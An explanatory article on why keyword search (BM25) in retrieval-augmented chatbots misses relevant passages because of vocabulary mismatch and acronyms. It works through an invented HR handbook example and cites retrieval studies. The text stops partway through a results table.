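# Vocabulary mismatch and acronyms in retrieval-augmented chatbots: how keyword search misses relevant passages

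## How a retrieval chatbot finds its passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for building chatbots that answer from a chosen collection of documents, such as a company handbook, a law firm's files or a hospital's records. The software searches the collection for short passages that seem relevant to the question and gives a few of them to a large language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT), which writes the answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that the search is added because a model answering without it often gets facts wrong and lacks information about an organisation's private documents and events after its training. The chatbot depends on this search, and many searches match words literally, so they can miss relevant passages when the person asking and the person who wrote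 the document chose different words.

In an invented example, an employee of an American company asks the staff handbook chatbot, "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?" PTO is paid time off, which employees build up over the year. FMLA is the Family and Medical Leave Act, the US law that lets eligible employees take unpaid leave for a new child, a sick relative or their own illness, and people commonly use the initials for the leave itself. Two passages of the handbook are relevant.

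> Passage A: "Employees on family and medical leave continue to accrue annual leave at the standard rate."
>
> Passage B: "PTO requests go to your manager ten days ahead; PTO taken without approval is unpaid."

Passage A contains the answer, which is yes. Passage B is about booking days off, and its last few words could easily mislead someone looking there for an answer.

General knowledge would not answer the question either. Under *Equivalent position* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), an employee may keep accruing benefits during unpaid FMLA leave but is not entitled to. In *FMLA 109*, a letter replying to an enquiry, the Department of Labor ties accrual strictly to the employer's established policies. So even a model that knows the law perfectly needs passage A.

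### From handbook to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages, also called chunks. There is no agreed size. Jurafsky and Martin give 100 tokens as a typical figure (a token is a word or a fragment of one). OpenAI's search service for developers defaults to 800 tokens, according to its guide, *Retrieval*. Each passage repeats 400 tokens of the one before, so a sentence cut at a boundary usually appears whole in the neighboring passage. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used passages of 1,200 tokens with an overlap of 100, which turned 511,959 documents into 737,878 passages.

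Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones add noise to the answers. In the handbook, a 1,200-token passage would include A's neighbours, one of which might contain "FMLA", but a 15-word passage would leave them out.

Next the software indexes the passages, storing them in a form that it can search without rereading them all. In the basic procedure that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the software retrieves the k passages that rank highest for a question, puts them into a prompt with the question, and has the model write the answer. Wang and colleagues set k to 5. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. Wang and colleagues' prompt also told the model to use only the supplied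 passages and to say when they did not contain enough information to answer.

Passage A can drop out at the ranking step. Suppose that twenty passages in the handbook contain "PTO" or "FMLA", and that k is 5. A literal search will almost certainly rank all twenty ahead of A, which shares only the word "on" with the question, so A will not be among the five passages the model receives. If the system searches only once, no later step can recover A, because a stronger model or a better prompt would still work with the same five passages. Many pipelines add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the first results before the cut. This could lift A from rank 21 to rank 2, but only if the first search returned enough results to include A.

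Barnett and colleagues met this failure while building three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for a university course and a question-answerer for biomedical articles. They call it "Missed the Top Ranked Documents", meaning that the answer is in the collection but ranks too low for the system to return it. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing RAG systems, still uses the category. It puts a wrong answer there when less than 70% of the sentences that support the right answer remain after ranking. The threshold is below 100% because systems often answer correctly from part of the evidence. When the only supporting sentence is one like A, a system that misses it has no other evidence to answer from.

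### Matching words and matching meaning

RAG does not prescribe a search method. *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which looks at RAG from the older field of information retrieval, describes search as a pluggable component, much as it was in the question-answering systems of the early 2000s. Most RAG systems now use one or both of two kinds of search.

Lexical retrieval ranks passages by the exact words they share with the query. Its index, like the one at the back of a book, lists the passages that contain each word, along with how often it appears in each. The software looks up each word of the question and scores the passages listed, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight than common ones. A passage on none of the lists scores zero, and the search can ignore it. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation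 with Large Language Models* (2025) states that this kind of scoring "cannot retrieve relevant content without lexical overlap". Passage A is on the list for "on", along with much of the handbook, while Passage B scores much higher because it is on the far shorter list for "PTO", with a count of two.

Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The same kind of network embeds the question, and the software returns the passages whose numbers lie closest, even if they share no words with the question. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 0% on word overlap and 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap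 and 28% on embedding similarity, so ranking by shared words would put it first. A dense retriever would have a fair chance of ranking passage A above B, though that depends on what the network has learned about the two acronyms, and dense retrieval has its own failures.

The problem with A is vocabulary mismatch, where the question and a relevant passage use different words for the same thing. Jurafsky and Martin, who credit the idea to 1987 work by George Furnas and colleagues, describe the searcher as having to guess which words the writer of the answer used. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who types "laptop" when the document has "notebook computer". The handbook question uses "PTO" for "annual leave", "FMLA" for "family and medical leave", and "earn" for "accrue". These mismatches aren't mistakes, since staff and the people who draft handbooks use different words.

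### Counting what the search finds

To measure a search, someone first has to mark which passages are relevant to each test question. Recall@k is the share of those passages that appear in the first k results. For the PTO question, only A is relevant, so recall@5 is either 1 or 0. When a broader question has several relevant passages, recall can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the employee asks what kinds of leave the company offers, and the search places the four relevant passages at ranks 2, 5, 9 and 31.

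| k | Relevant passages in the first k | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

Recall can only rise as k, the number of passages retrieved, grows, but the extra passages don't necessarily help the model. *CodeGrep* (2026), a study of search tools for AI programming agents, found that going from two files to five raised recall, but a smaller share of the files was relevant, the prompts grew longer, and the extra files did not help the agent.

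Recall@k also ignores order within the first k. The other common measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), scores the first ten results and gives more weight to relevant passages nearer the top. In its simplest form, a relevant passage at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so rank 1 scores 1, rank 2 scores 0.63 and rank 9 scores 0.30. The total is then divided by the highest total any ordering could reach. For the leave question, the passages at ranks 2, 5 and 9 add up to 1.32, and the one at rank 31 adds nothing. A perfect ranking, with all four at the top, would total 2.56, so nDCG@10 is 0.51. If the first three were at ranks 1, 2 and 3 instead, nDCG@10 would rise to 0.83, while recall@10 would stay at 0.75.

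The two measures can move in opposite directions. *InfiniSearch* (2026) reports BM25 results on a 2024 test set from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations sponsored by the US government. BM25's nDCG@10 was 0.47, but its recall@100 was only 0.14, which can happen when a question has far more relevant documents than fit in the top ten. Adding machine-generated keywords to the queries raised nDCG@10 to 0.52 but lowered recall@100 to 0.12. That change helps a chatbot that passes on the top ten results, but may well hurt one that sends the first hundred to a reranker.

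A single recall@5 score can hide how often search finds only some of the relevant passages and how much the results depend on the size of the collection. Wang and colleagues tested BM25 on the documents of a fictional company. In their smallest collection, 1,144 documents, average recall@5 was 75.1%. The top five held at least one relevant passage for 94.7% of the answerable questions but all the relevant passages for only 56.4%. The researchers then kept the questions and relevant documents fixed and added background documents, which competed for the same five places, until the collection had 511,959 documents. On a sample of 150 questions, BM25 found at least one relevant document for 71.6%. Many of the questions were generated from the documents, so they probably share more of the documents' wording than a real employee's questions would.

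### Why literal search survives

Chatbots still match words in 2026 partly because many questions depend on an exact string, such as a product code or a surname. Someone who types an error code wants results for that code, not one that is nearly the same. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their main result. At full scale, answer quality scored 50.5 out of 100 with BM25 and 29.9 with dense retrieval, and they recommend BM25 as the default for collections of this kind. Their test leans towards word matching, because they planted documents that were close in meaning to the right one but factually wrong, and they used a small embedding model. Still, BM25 stayed ahead when they reworded the questions, by 63.9 to 51.8 on the smallest collection.

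BM25 also takes little compute and needs no training. *CodeGrep* puts a BM25 lookup at under 10 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues built their BM25 index without running any model, whereas their dense index required running 659 million tokens through one. BM25 does slow down on collections far larger than any staff handbook. In *Hierarchical BM25*, Deshpande and Sundararaman (2026) estimate that an ordinary index of a billion documents takes up about 400 gigabytes and needs 4 to 12 seconds per query when stored on disk.

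A lexical index also does not depend on an embedding model. Barnett and colleagues point out that switching to a new embedding model means indexing every passage again. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), which tests language models on the exam for US nuclear reactor operators, used BM25 because its ranking can be reproduced from the documents alone.

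Few large systems now rely on keyword search alone, though. Deshpande and Sundararaman call it standard practice to run lexical and dense retrieval together and merge the results. OpenAI's tool for searching uploaded files, documented in *File search*, also combines the two. A finding from code search suggests why it is hard to drop either method. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 beat dense retrieval outright on 24% of the queries in one set and 21% in another, and none of the classifiers or language models that the researchers tried could predict from a query which method would win.

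The last advantage of a lexical index is that people can inspect it. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that the index shows, before any search runs, whether a word occurs in the collection and in how many documents. The handbook's administrator can look up "FMLA", read the list of passages that contain it, and notice that passage A is missing. An embedding of passage A is a row of several hundred numbers, in which the administrator can't look up a word.

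## How keyword ranking scores a passage

BM25 comes from Okapi, a search system that Stephen Robertson and his colleagues entered in the 1994 round of TREC, and many search engines still run a version of it. Its scores are simple enough to calculate by hand. For the handbook question, "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?", BM25 gives a good score to passage B, which is about booking days off, and a score near zero to passage A, which has the answer.

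Suppose the handbook has 1,000 passages that average 15 words, and passages A and B are each 15 words long. "PTO" appears in 20 of the 1,000 passages and "FMLA" in none, because the HR department always writes out "family and medical leave".

### The inverted index

Search engineers call the word-by-word index behind keyword search an inverted index. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into a dictionary, which holds every word in the collection and often the number of passages that contain it, and the postings lists, which record where each word occurs. A few rows of the handbook's index might look like this:

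| Word | Passages containing it | Postings list (occurrences) |
|---|---|---|
| leave | 45 | A (2), … |
| on | 600 | A (1), … |
| pto | 20 | B (2), … |
| unpaid | 12 | B (1), … |

The table has no row for "FMLA". In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set up the scoring so that a question word missing from a passage weighs exactly zero. The software can therefore find every passage that has a score by merging only the lists of passages that contain the question's words. The zero weight makes keyword search fast, but it also causes the search to miss passage A.

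### The BM25 formula

For each word of the question, BM25 gives a passage some points, and the passage's score is the sum.

> points = IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))
>
> IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and Lavg is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The developer sets k₁ and b. They default to 1.2 and 0.75 in Apache Lucene, the open-source library that Elasticsearch and many other search products run on, according to its documentation, *Class BM25Similarity*. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a study of searching a person's old chat messages, used this formula with the same values.

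**IDF**, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. "PTO" is in 20 of the 1,000 passages, so its IDF is ln(1 + 980.5/20.5), or about 3.89. "On" is in 600 and has an IDF of about 0.51. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) explain in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* that the original IDF is negative for any word found in more than half of the documents, and that Lucene adds 1 inside the logarithm to prevent this. Without the 1, "on" would have an IDF of −0.41, and passage A would lose points for containing a word from the question.

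**Saturation** limits the reward for repeating a word. With k₁ at 1.2, an average-length passage that mentions "PTO" once gets 3.89 points. Two mentions give 5.35, three give 6.11 and ten give 7.64, but the score always stays below 8.55. Robertson and Zaragoza reason that repetition is only a clue to whether a text is about the word's subject, so once it is fairly clear that the text is, further mentions add little. A higher k₁ makes the points level off more slowly.

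The parameter b controls **length normalisation**. A long document may use a word more often because its author is wordy, in which case the count should shrink in proportion to length, or because it covers more material, in which case it shouldn't. Robertson and Zaragoza compromise by letting b range from 0, which makes no correction for length, to 1, which corrects fully. With b at 0.75, a passage with two mentions of "PTO" scores 4.17 if it is twice the average length and 6.22 if it is half. Chatbot developers usually cut documents into passages of similar size, so b probably matters less to them than to someone searching whole documents.

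The (k₁ + 1) in the numerator is a convenience that makes a single mention in an average-length passage score exactly the word's IDF. Some versions, including Lucene's, leave it out, which divides every score by 2.2 and doesn't change the order of the passages.

Robertson and Zaragoza suggest setting k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8, but note that the best values depend on the documents and queries. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, tested several settings on BEIR, a benchmark made up of many different search collections. Average nDCG@10 was 0.399 at Lucene's defaults and 0.411 with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. The lower settings had much larger effects on individual collections, raising the score from 0.503 to 0.638 on a fact-checking collection and cutting it from 0.487 to 0.408 on one where the task is to find counter-arguments.

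The exact version of the formula matters less. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight variants on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences between them. They add that ordinary choices in preparing the text, such as which stop words to drop, often make a bigger difference.

### Scoring the two handbook passages

Passage B contains one word from the question, "PTO", which appears twice, so it scores 5.35. Passage A shares only the word "on" with the question. Many search engines delete such common words, known as stop words, before indexing, and in those engines passage A scores 0. An engine that keeps stop words gives it 0.51, still well below every passage that mentions "PTO".

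"FMLA" adds nothing to either passage's score, although it is the most distinctive word in the question. A word found in no passage would have an IDF of 7.60, nearly twice that of "PTO", but f is zero in every passage, so the IDF is multiplied by zero. Lù notes that two variants, BM25L and BM25+, give points for absent words, but every passage without the word gets the same number of points, so these points cannot help A overtake B.

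If the employee had typed only "FMLA", the search would have returned an empty list, and the chatbot could have replied that it found nothing. Because the question also contains "PTO", the search returns a full list of wrong passages, which may not be about time off at all. If "earn" occurs in only eight passages, its IDF is 4.77, so a passage on how to earn a referral bonus outranks one that mentions "PTO" once. AI programming agents have the same problem when they search code with BM25. According to *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026), distracting files reach the model, the model writes a wrong patch, and people blame the model.

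It is hard to tell from the score alone that a passage is irrelevant. Robertson and Zaragoza start from the probability that a document is relevant, but they drop whatever does not affect the order of the results, and they caution that the final score is hard to turn back into a probability. B's score of 5.35 therefore does not mean that it is fairly relevant. A perfect answer that mentioned "PTO" once would score only 3.89, so a developer can't pick a cut-off that removes B and keeps that answer.

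The derivation also assumes that words outside the question have no bearing on relevance. Robertson and Zaragoza present this as a neutral starting point when there is no evidence about other words, and relax it by adding words to the query when there is. The assumption is badly wrong for the handbook, where "annual leave" is about the best evidence of relevance a passage could offer.

A longer question does not necessarily help. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, report that many current implementations count a word each time it appears in the question. In those implementations, a message that mentions "PTO" three times triples passage B's score to 16.04 and leaves passage A's unchanged. The BM25 in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* counts a repeated word only once. On BRIGHT, a benchmark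 of long questions that take some reasoning to answer, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that applying BM25's weighting to the question as well, which dampens repetition and gives rare words extra weight, raised average nDCG@10 from 0.137 to 0.148. The gain mostly did not carry over to five other sets of benchmarks.

### Preparing the text

BM25 compares strings of characters, so whether two words match depends on how the software processes the text first. It must process questions and passages in the same way, or even identical words may fail to match. The *English analyzer* in OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, follows a typical order. It splits the text into words, strips the possessive "'s", converts everything to lower case, removes stop words, and stems what is left.

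Any text dropped during splitting, or tokenisation, never enters the index. Lù's default rule keeps only strings of two or more letters or digits, so the C in "vitamin C" disappears. It also turns "401(k)", the American retirement plan, into "401", so an employee who types "401k" gets no match. In *AgentIR*, Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian (2026) attribute a small gap between their search engine and Lucene on a set of finance questions to details of this kind, including "401(k)". The splitter in the LINE study, which worked on Japanese chats, generally discarded words written in hiragana, one of the three Japanese scripts.

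Lower-casing lets "Requests" at the start of a sentence match "requests" in the middle of one, but it also makes "IT", as in the IT department, match the pronoun "it".

Stemming cuts words back to a common root so that different forms match. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces "accrue", "accrued" and "accruing" to "accru", but its rules about word endings miss some forms. It leaves "accrual" unchanged, so a question about "PTO accrual" does not match "accrue". It also reduces "earnings" to "earn", so the handbook question now matches any passage about earnings statements. Not all software stems by default. In Elastic's example of output from Elasticsearch's standard analyzer, "foxes" and "jumped" keep their endings.

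Removing stop words used to be routine, but Jurafsky and Martin write that it is now much less common, partly because IDF already gives little weight to very common words such as "on". They add that a typical stop list reduces "to be or not to be" to "not". Elastic's standard analyzer keeps stop words by default, so passage A would still get its 0.51.

| Question | Passage | What makes them match |
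|---|---|---|
| Requests | requests | Lower-casing |
| manager's | manager | Stripping the possessive |
| request | requests | Stemming |
| accruing | accrue | Stemming |
| accrual | accrue | Nothing (the Porter stemmer keeps them apart) |
| take | taken | Nothing (irregular form) |
| earn | accrue | Nothing (synonyms) |
| PTO | annual leave | Nothing (acronym and synonym) |
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | Nothing (everyday and technical terms) |

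None of these steps can connect words that are spelled differently but mean the same, because they all work on spelling. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a test of chatbot memory, in which the question was which book the user had finished. The user's old message said "I just wrapped up" and named *The Nightingale*. The chatbot could not answer with BM25 but answered correctly with dense retrieval. In *BMX*, Li, Lipp and colleagues (2024) also point to the opposite problem, where one spelling has several meanings. A search for "leave" will also find an instruction to leave your badge at reception.

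Across whole benchmarks, stemming improves retrieval slightly and stop lists barely change it. Lù ran BM25 on 15 BEIR collections, and the average nDCG@10 was 0.383 with neither, 0.384 with a stop list, 0.396 with stemming and 0.397 with both. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on four collections, the score rose from 0.286 with neither to 0.302 with both. In Lù's tests, stemming helped most on a collection of near-duplicate questions from Quora, where it raised the score from 0.742 to 0.797, but it lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.334 on a collection of arguments.

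Tokenisation can matter far more when the text is not ordinary prose. In *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization*, a reweighted version of BM25 raised nDCG@10 from 0.258 to 0.487 on a search of 182,000 pieces of Go code. The gain collapsed once the researchers changed the tokeniser to index each name in the code both whole and in parts, which gave ordinary BM25 the evidence it had been missing.

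### What a larger k can recover

Sending the model more passages works when the relevant passage matches the question weakly. Suppose the handbook also has a passage C: "Your PTO continues to build up at the standard rate during family and medical leave." C answers the question, but it scores only 3.89 because it mentions "PTO" once. Passages of similar length that mention "PTO" twice outrank it, as do the eight that contain "earn". C probably won't reach the model if k is 5, but it probably will if k is 30, since only 28 passages contain "PTO" or "earn".

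If the software has removed "on", passage A is on none of the lists that the search fetches, so raising k does not help the search find it. Software that computes a score for every passage, as Lù's does, may still fill a long list of results with passages that scored zero. With k at 50 and 28 real matches, 22 places remain for 972 tied passages, so A has about a 2% chance of getting one.

If the software keeps "on", passage A gets a score, and a large enough k will include it. But about 600 passages contain "on", and nothing about A ranks it above the others. Including A could easily take a k of 300, and the model would then read nearly a third of the handbook to find one sentence.

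## How often questions and documents use different words

Passage A ranks lower because its author wrote "annual leave" and the employee typed "PTO". In the early 1980s, researchers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, measured how often people use different words for the same thing. They did this by asking people to name things, with no search engine involved.

### Two people, one thing

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, recorded the words people chose unprompted for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. The researchers calculated that if the computer accepts only the one word its designer picked for a thing, users' attempts fail 80 to 90% of the time.

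If half of a company's staff say "PTO", 30% say "vacation" and 20% say "annual leave", the chance that two of them, picked at random, use the same term is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Agreement below 0.20 means that people use more than three terms.

The same four researchers had described several of the experiments in more detail in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, people looked at a text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for another typist. Each of the 25 kinds of correction, such as deleting a word or moving a paragraph, came up twice. The chance that two people used the same main verb for the same correction was 0.08, and the chance that one person used the same verb both times was only 0.34. For 24 of the 25 kinds, the most popular verb was not the command name in the Unix text editor that the researchers'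 colleagues used.

People can recognise many descriptions that they would not have written themselves, but a keyword index cannot. In another experiment, 337 students described 50 common items without naming them, and 25 other people guessed the items correctly about 80% of the time.

Stemming would not have closed the gap, because the researchers had already ignored capitalization, stripped word endings and dropped words like "the" before counting, much as a search engine does. The problem also does not seem to be limited to amateurs. *Improving the retrieval of information from external sources* (Dumais, 1991) cites other studies that found similarly poor agreement among people who index documents and among expert searchers.

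These figures are not miss rates for a chatbot, because the 1983 analyses mostly compared one word or short phrase with another. A question has several words and a passage has dozens, so the two have many more chances to share a word.

### The lawyers who expected 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's STAIRS, a working search engine, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company's lawyers needed for a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as San Francisco's suit against the contractors building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, with $237 million at stake.

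The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to any request. Two of them wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into searches. The paralegals sent back results and revised the searches until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory. Blair and Maron then randomly sampled documents that the searches had not returned, from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from.

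Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents on average, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper estimates because the samples covered only part of the collection. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed.

The lawyers were satisfied because, on average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they did not see the ones the search had missed. They knew the case well, but could not have remembered all 350,000 pages.

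Blair and Maron blame the low recall on the assumption that searchers can foresee the words in the documents they want. The lawsuit concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" with some relevant names. Other relevant documents called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People criticising someone tended to write "accident", while those who might have been at fault preferred something like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting alluded to the accident with an opening remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that turned up relevant documents.

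Blair and Maron spent a 40-hour week following a single topic, which the searchers knew as "trap correction". Some documents called it "wire warp", and others called it the "shunt correction system". The inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city used "air truck". Blair and Maron stopped there because they had run out of time.

Requiring several words in a search also contributed to the low recall. Some single words matched more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words, and STAIRS then returned only documents that contained all of them. Blair and Maron calculate the effect from two probabilities for each word: that the searcher thinks of it, and that a relevant document contains it. If all of these probabilities are 0.7, a five-word search finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents. If they are all 0.5, it finds fewer than one in a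 thousand.

The 20% figure would be a poor forecast of a modern chatbot's recall. BM25 can return a passage even if it lacks one of the query's words, and a chatbot often needs just one good passage, whereas the lawyers wanted nearly all of them. However, the paralegals had an advantage over a chatbot that searches only once, because they revised their searches many times.

People in the field disagreed at the time about how unusual the result was. According to Blair, IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80 to 90%. In 1986, the search researcher Gerard Salton replied that the study's result was typical of working systems, and even good. If he was right, the problem was not limited to STAIRS.

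### The probability that a word is absent

A more useful number for BM25 is the proportion of relevant documents that do not contain a particular query word, which Zhao and Callan (2012) call the term mismatch probability. If four handbook passages answer a question and only one contains "PTO", the mismatch probability of "PTO" for that question is 0.75. Zhao and Callan (2010) used the complement, 0.25 in this example, and called it the word's necessity.

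They estimated that an average query word is absent from 30 to 40% of relevant documents. The table uses 35% for every word and assumes that each word is absent independently of the others.

| Words in the query | Relevant documents with all of them | Relevant documents with none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 42% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.5% |

The middle column applies to searches that require every query word, like those in STAIRS. Such a search misses more relevant documents with each added word. BM25 fails completely only in the cases in the last column, which quickly become rare as the query gets longer. Most mismatches under BM25 are partial. With three query words, about 68% of relevant documents contain one or two of them, and irrelevant documents that contain more may rank higher. Whether the relevant documents reach the top five depends on which words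 they lack and on the other documents in the collection.

The last column is calculated as if a passage lacks each query word independently of the others, which is too optimistic. A lawyer who writes "family and medical leave" in full probably also writes "accrue" and "annual leave", so a passage that lacks one query word is more likely to lack the others. Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages are in plain language and lack any given query word with probability 0.2, while the other 30% are in formal language and lack it with probability 0.7. The average is still 0.35, but the share of relevant passages with none of three query words rises from 4% to 11%. Nearly all of those are formal, like passage A.

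Zhao and Callan also say that a word's chance of being absent depends on how central it is to the topic, whether it has synonyms, and how abstract it is. Earlier researchers had either assumed the same probability for every word or estimated it from IDF, and Zhao and Callan report that neither method worked very well. In the handbook question, for instance, "FMLA" has the highest IDF, but passage A does not contain it.

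### What rewording did to one chatbot in 2026

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) reports a September 2026 test of his own system on questions that avoid the words its search depends on. The system supplies a language model with text from a collection of pages covering 8,146 concepts. The pages contain prose and links to other concepts, with labels such as "requires" or "uses". The system finds pages by matching the words of the question against an index of page titles.

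O'Hare generated 510 questions from the links, such as what a given concept requires. The correct answers were the names of the linked concepts, so he could use text matching to check whether the retrieved text contained them. He calls the average share of answer names found in the retrieved text the copy ceiling, because a program that copied out everything it retrieved would get that score. For the original questions, the copy ceiling was 0.964.

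He then had the language model GPT-4.1 reword each question so that it kept its meaning but used none of the words in the title of the concept it asked about. A rewording passed only if it also avoided naming the answer and, in the same model's judgement, still asked about the same relation. The software allowed up to four attempts per question and rejected 61 attempts, more than half of them for naming the answer. The model produced a passing rewording for 506 of the 510 questions.

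With the reworded questions, the share of answer names in the retrieved text fell from 0.964 to 0.328. For 326 of the 506 questions, or 64%, the retrieved text contained fewer than half of the answer names.

O'Hare had designed the software to fall back on semantic search, which is dense retrieval over the same pages, when the word search matched no titles. He left this fallback off by default, but worked out that it would have run for 2 of the 506 questions. In nearly every other case, a stray word in the question matched a title, so the word search returned pages, but often the wrong ones, as it does for the handbook question.

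A safeguard that runs only when a search returns nothing will miss searches that return the wrong passages. O'Hare recommends basing the safeguard on a measure of confidence in the search results instead. He thinks the most informative signal would be disagreement between word search and semantic search, but he did not test such a safeguard.

Semantic search would have helped. When O'Hare ran it on all 506 reworded questions, the share of answer names in the retrieved text was 0.596. On the 326 questions where word search had done badly, the share rose by 0.446 on average. These results imply that it fell by about 0.05 on the other 180, so replacing word search entirely would have made retrieval worse for some questions, even in this reworded set. O'Hare tested a reconstruction of the semantic search because the one built into the running system was unusable.

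The 0.328 figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots fail. The index contained only titles, whereas most chatbots index the full text, which would give a reworded question many more words to match. O'Hare also made the rewordings hard by banning every word of the title, though some real users would happen to use one. The original questions were too easy, because a template had put the title into each of them. Real questions presumably fall somewhere in between. If a quarter of them avoided the title entirely and the rest were like the originals, the average share would be about 0.81.

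The test also covers one developer's system, and language models wrote almost all of its pages. O'Hare measured the text that the search retrieved, not the answers. A model may already know the answer or may decline to give one, and he notes that studies of reworded questions usually find much smaller losses in accuracy. The finding about the safeguard does apply to other systems, because any search that matches single words will rarely return nothing.

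### What raises the rate

No single mismatch rate applies to every chatbot, but the measurements suggest what pushes it up or down.

Short questions are more likely to miss relevant documents. Cao, Nie and colleagues (2008) write that users' queries are usually too short to describe what they want, so important words are missing and the search covers the relevant documents poorly. In the table above, a one-word query shares no words with 35% of the relevant documents, compared with 0.5% for a five-word query. The words also have to be informative. "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?" has eight words, but only "earn", "PTO" and "FMLA" help much to identify the subject.

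Mismatch is worse in short passages. Zhao and Callan's estimates are for documents, but a chatbot searches pieces of documents. If a 1,200-token section on leave mentions "PTO" three times, at random places, and the software cuts it into twelve 100-token passages, the chance that any particular passage contains the word is 1 − (11/12)³, or about 23%. The passage with the answer may be more likely than average to contain "PTO", since it is about leave, but its author may also have written "PTO" in the previous paragraph and "it" in this one.

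Questions and documents may also use different words because the people who ask know less about the subject than the people who write, though the evidence for this is thin. In one of the Bell Laboratories experiments, cooks chose keywords for 188 recipes. Eight experts used 303 different words as their main keywords, eight novices used 252, and eight people in between used 220. The researchers speculated that experts have a large specialised vocabulary and novices a haphazard one. If so, novices would have trouble searching experts' texts, though the counts do not show how far the groups' words overlapped. Blair and Maron's searchers were insiders and still missed most of what they wanted. A patient searching clinical guidelines, or a new employee searching a handbook drafted by lawyers, would probably do worse.

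A company can measure how often this mismatch occurs in its own chatbot without running a language model. Someone collects about fifty questions that staff have asked, finds the passages that answer them, and counts how often each question's main words are missing from those passages. The questions have to come from users, because anyone who writes questions while looking at the documents will reuse the documents' words.

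## Why acronyms are missed or matched to the wrong thing

An acronym replaces several words with one. If an employee types "family and medical leave", BM25 has three useful words to match, and a passage that contains only "medical" and "leave" still gets a partial score. "FMLA" is a single word, so a passage that doesn't contain it gets no score for that part of the question. The acronym is often the rarest word in the question, so BM25 gives it the most weight.

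Suppose one of the handbook's 1,000 passages did contain "FMLA": "The FMLA notice hangs in the staff break room next to the fire evacuation plan." With an IDF of 6.50, the word alone would rank this passage above passage B, which scored 5.35 for two mentions of "PTO". The question about earning PTO would then bring back a passage about where a notice hangs, and passage A, which has the answer, would score no higher than before.

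Acronyms go wrong in five distinct ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

### The question and the passage use different forms

The handbook question has the acronym where passage A has the long form. The reverse also happens. An employee asks, "How much paid time off do I get?", and the passage with the answer reads, "New staff receive 15 days of PTO a year." The two have no words in common. Two abbreviations of the same term can also fail to match. German doctors may shorten coronary artery disease to "KHK" or to "CAD", according to *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of hospital discharge summaries.

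Sun, Wen and Yang (2026), in *ReSearch*, measured the effect of indexing both an abbreviation and its long form. They built a search engine for Earth science datasets, whose descriptions contain many abbreviated satellite and instrument names. Their software inserted the long form after each abbreviation it detected, so "MODIS" became "MODIS (Moderate Resolution Imaging Spectroradiometer)" and a query in either form could match.

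The test used 15 published papers. A language model listed the datasets each paper cited, and each paper's keywords became a query. A good search would return the datasets that paper cited. One paper was excluded because none of its datasets matched the catalogue, which left 14 queries.

| Search | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
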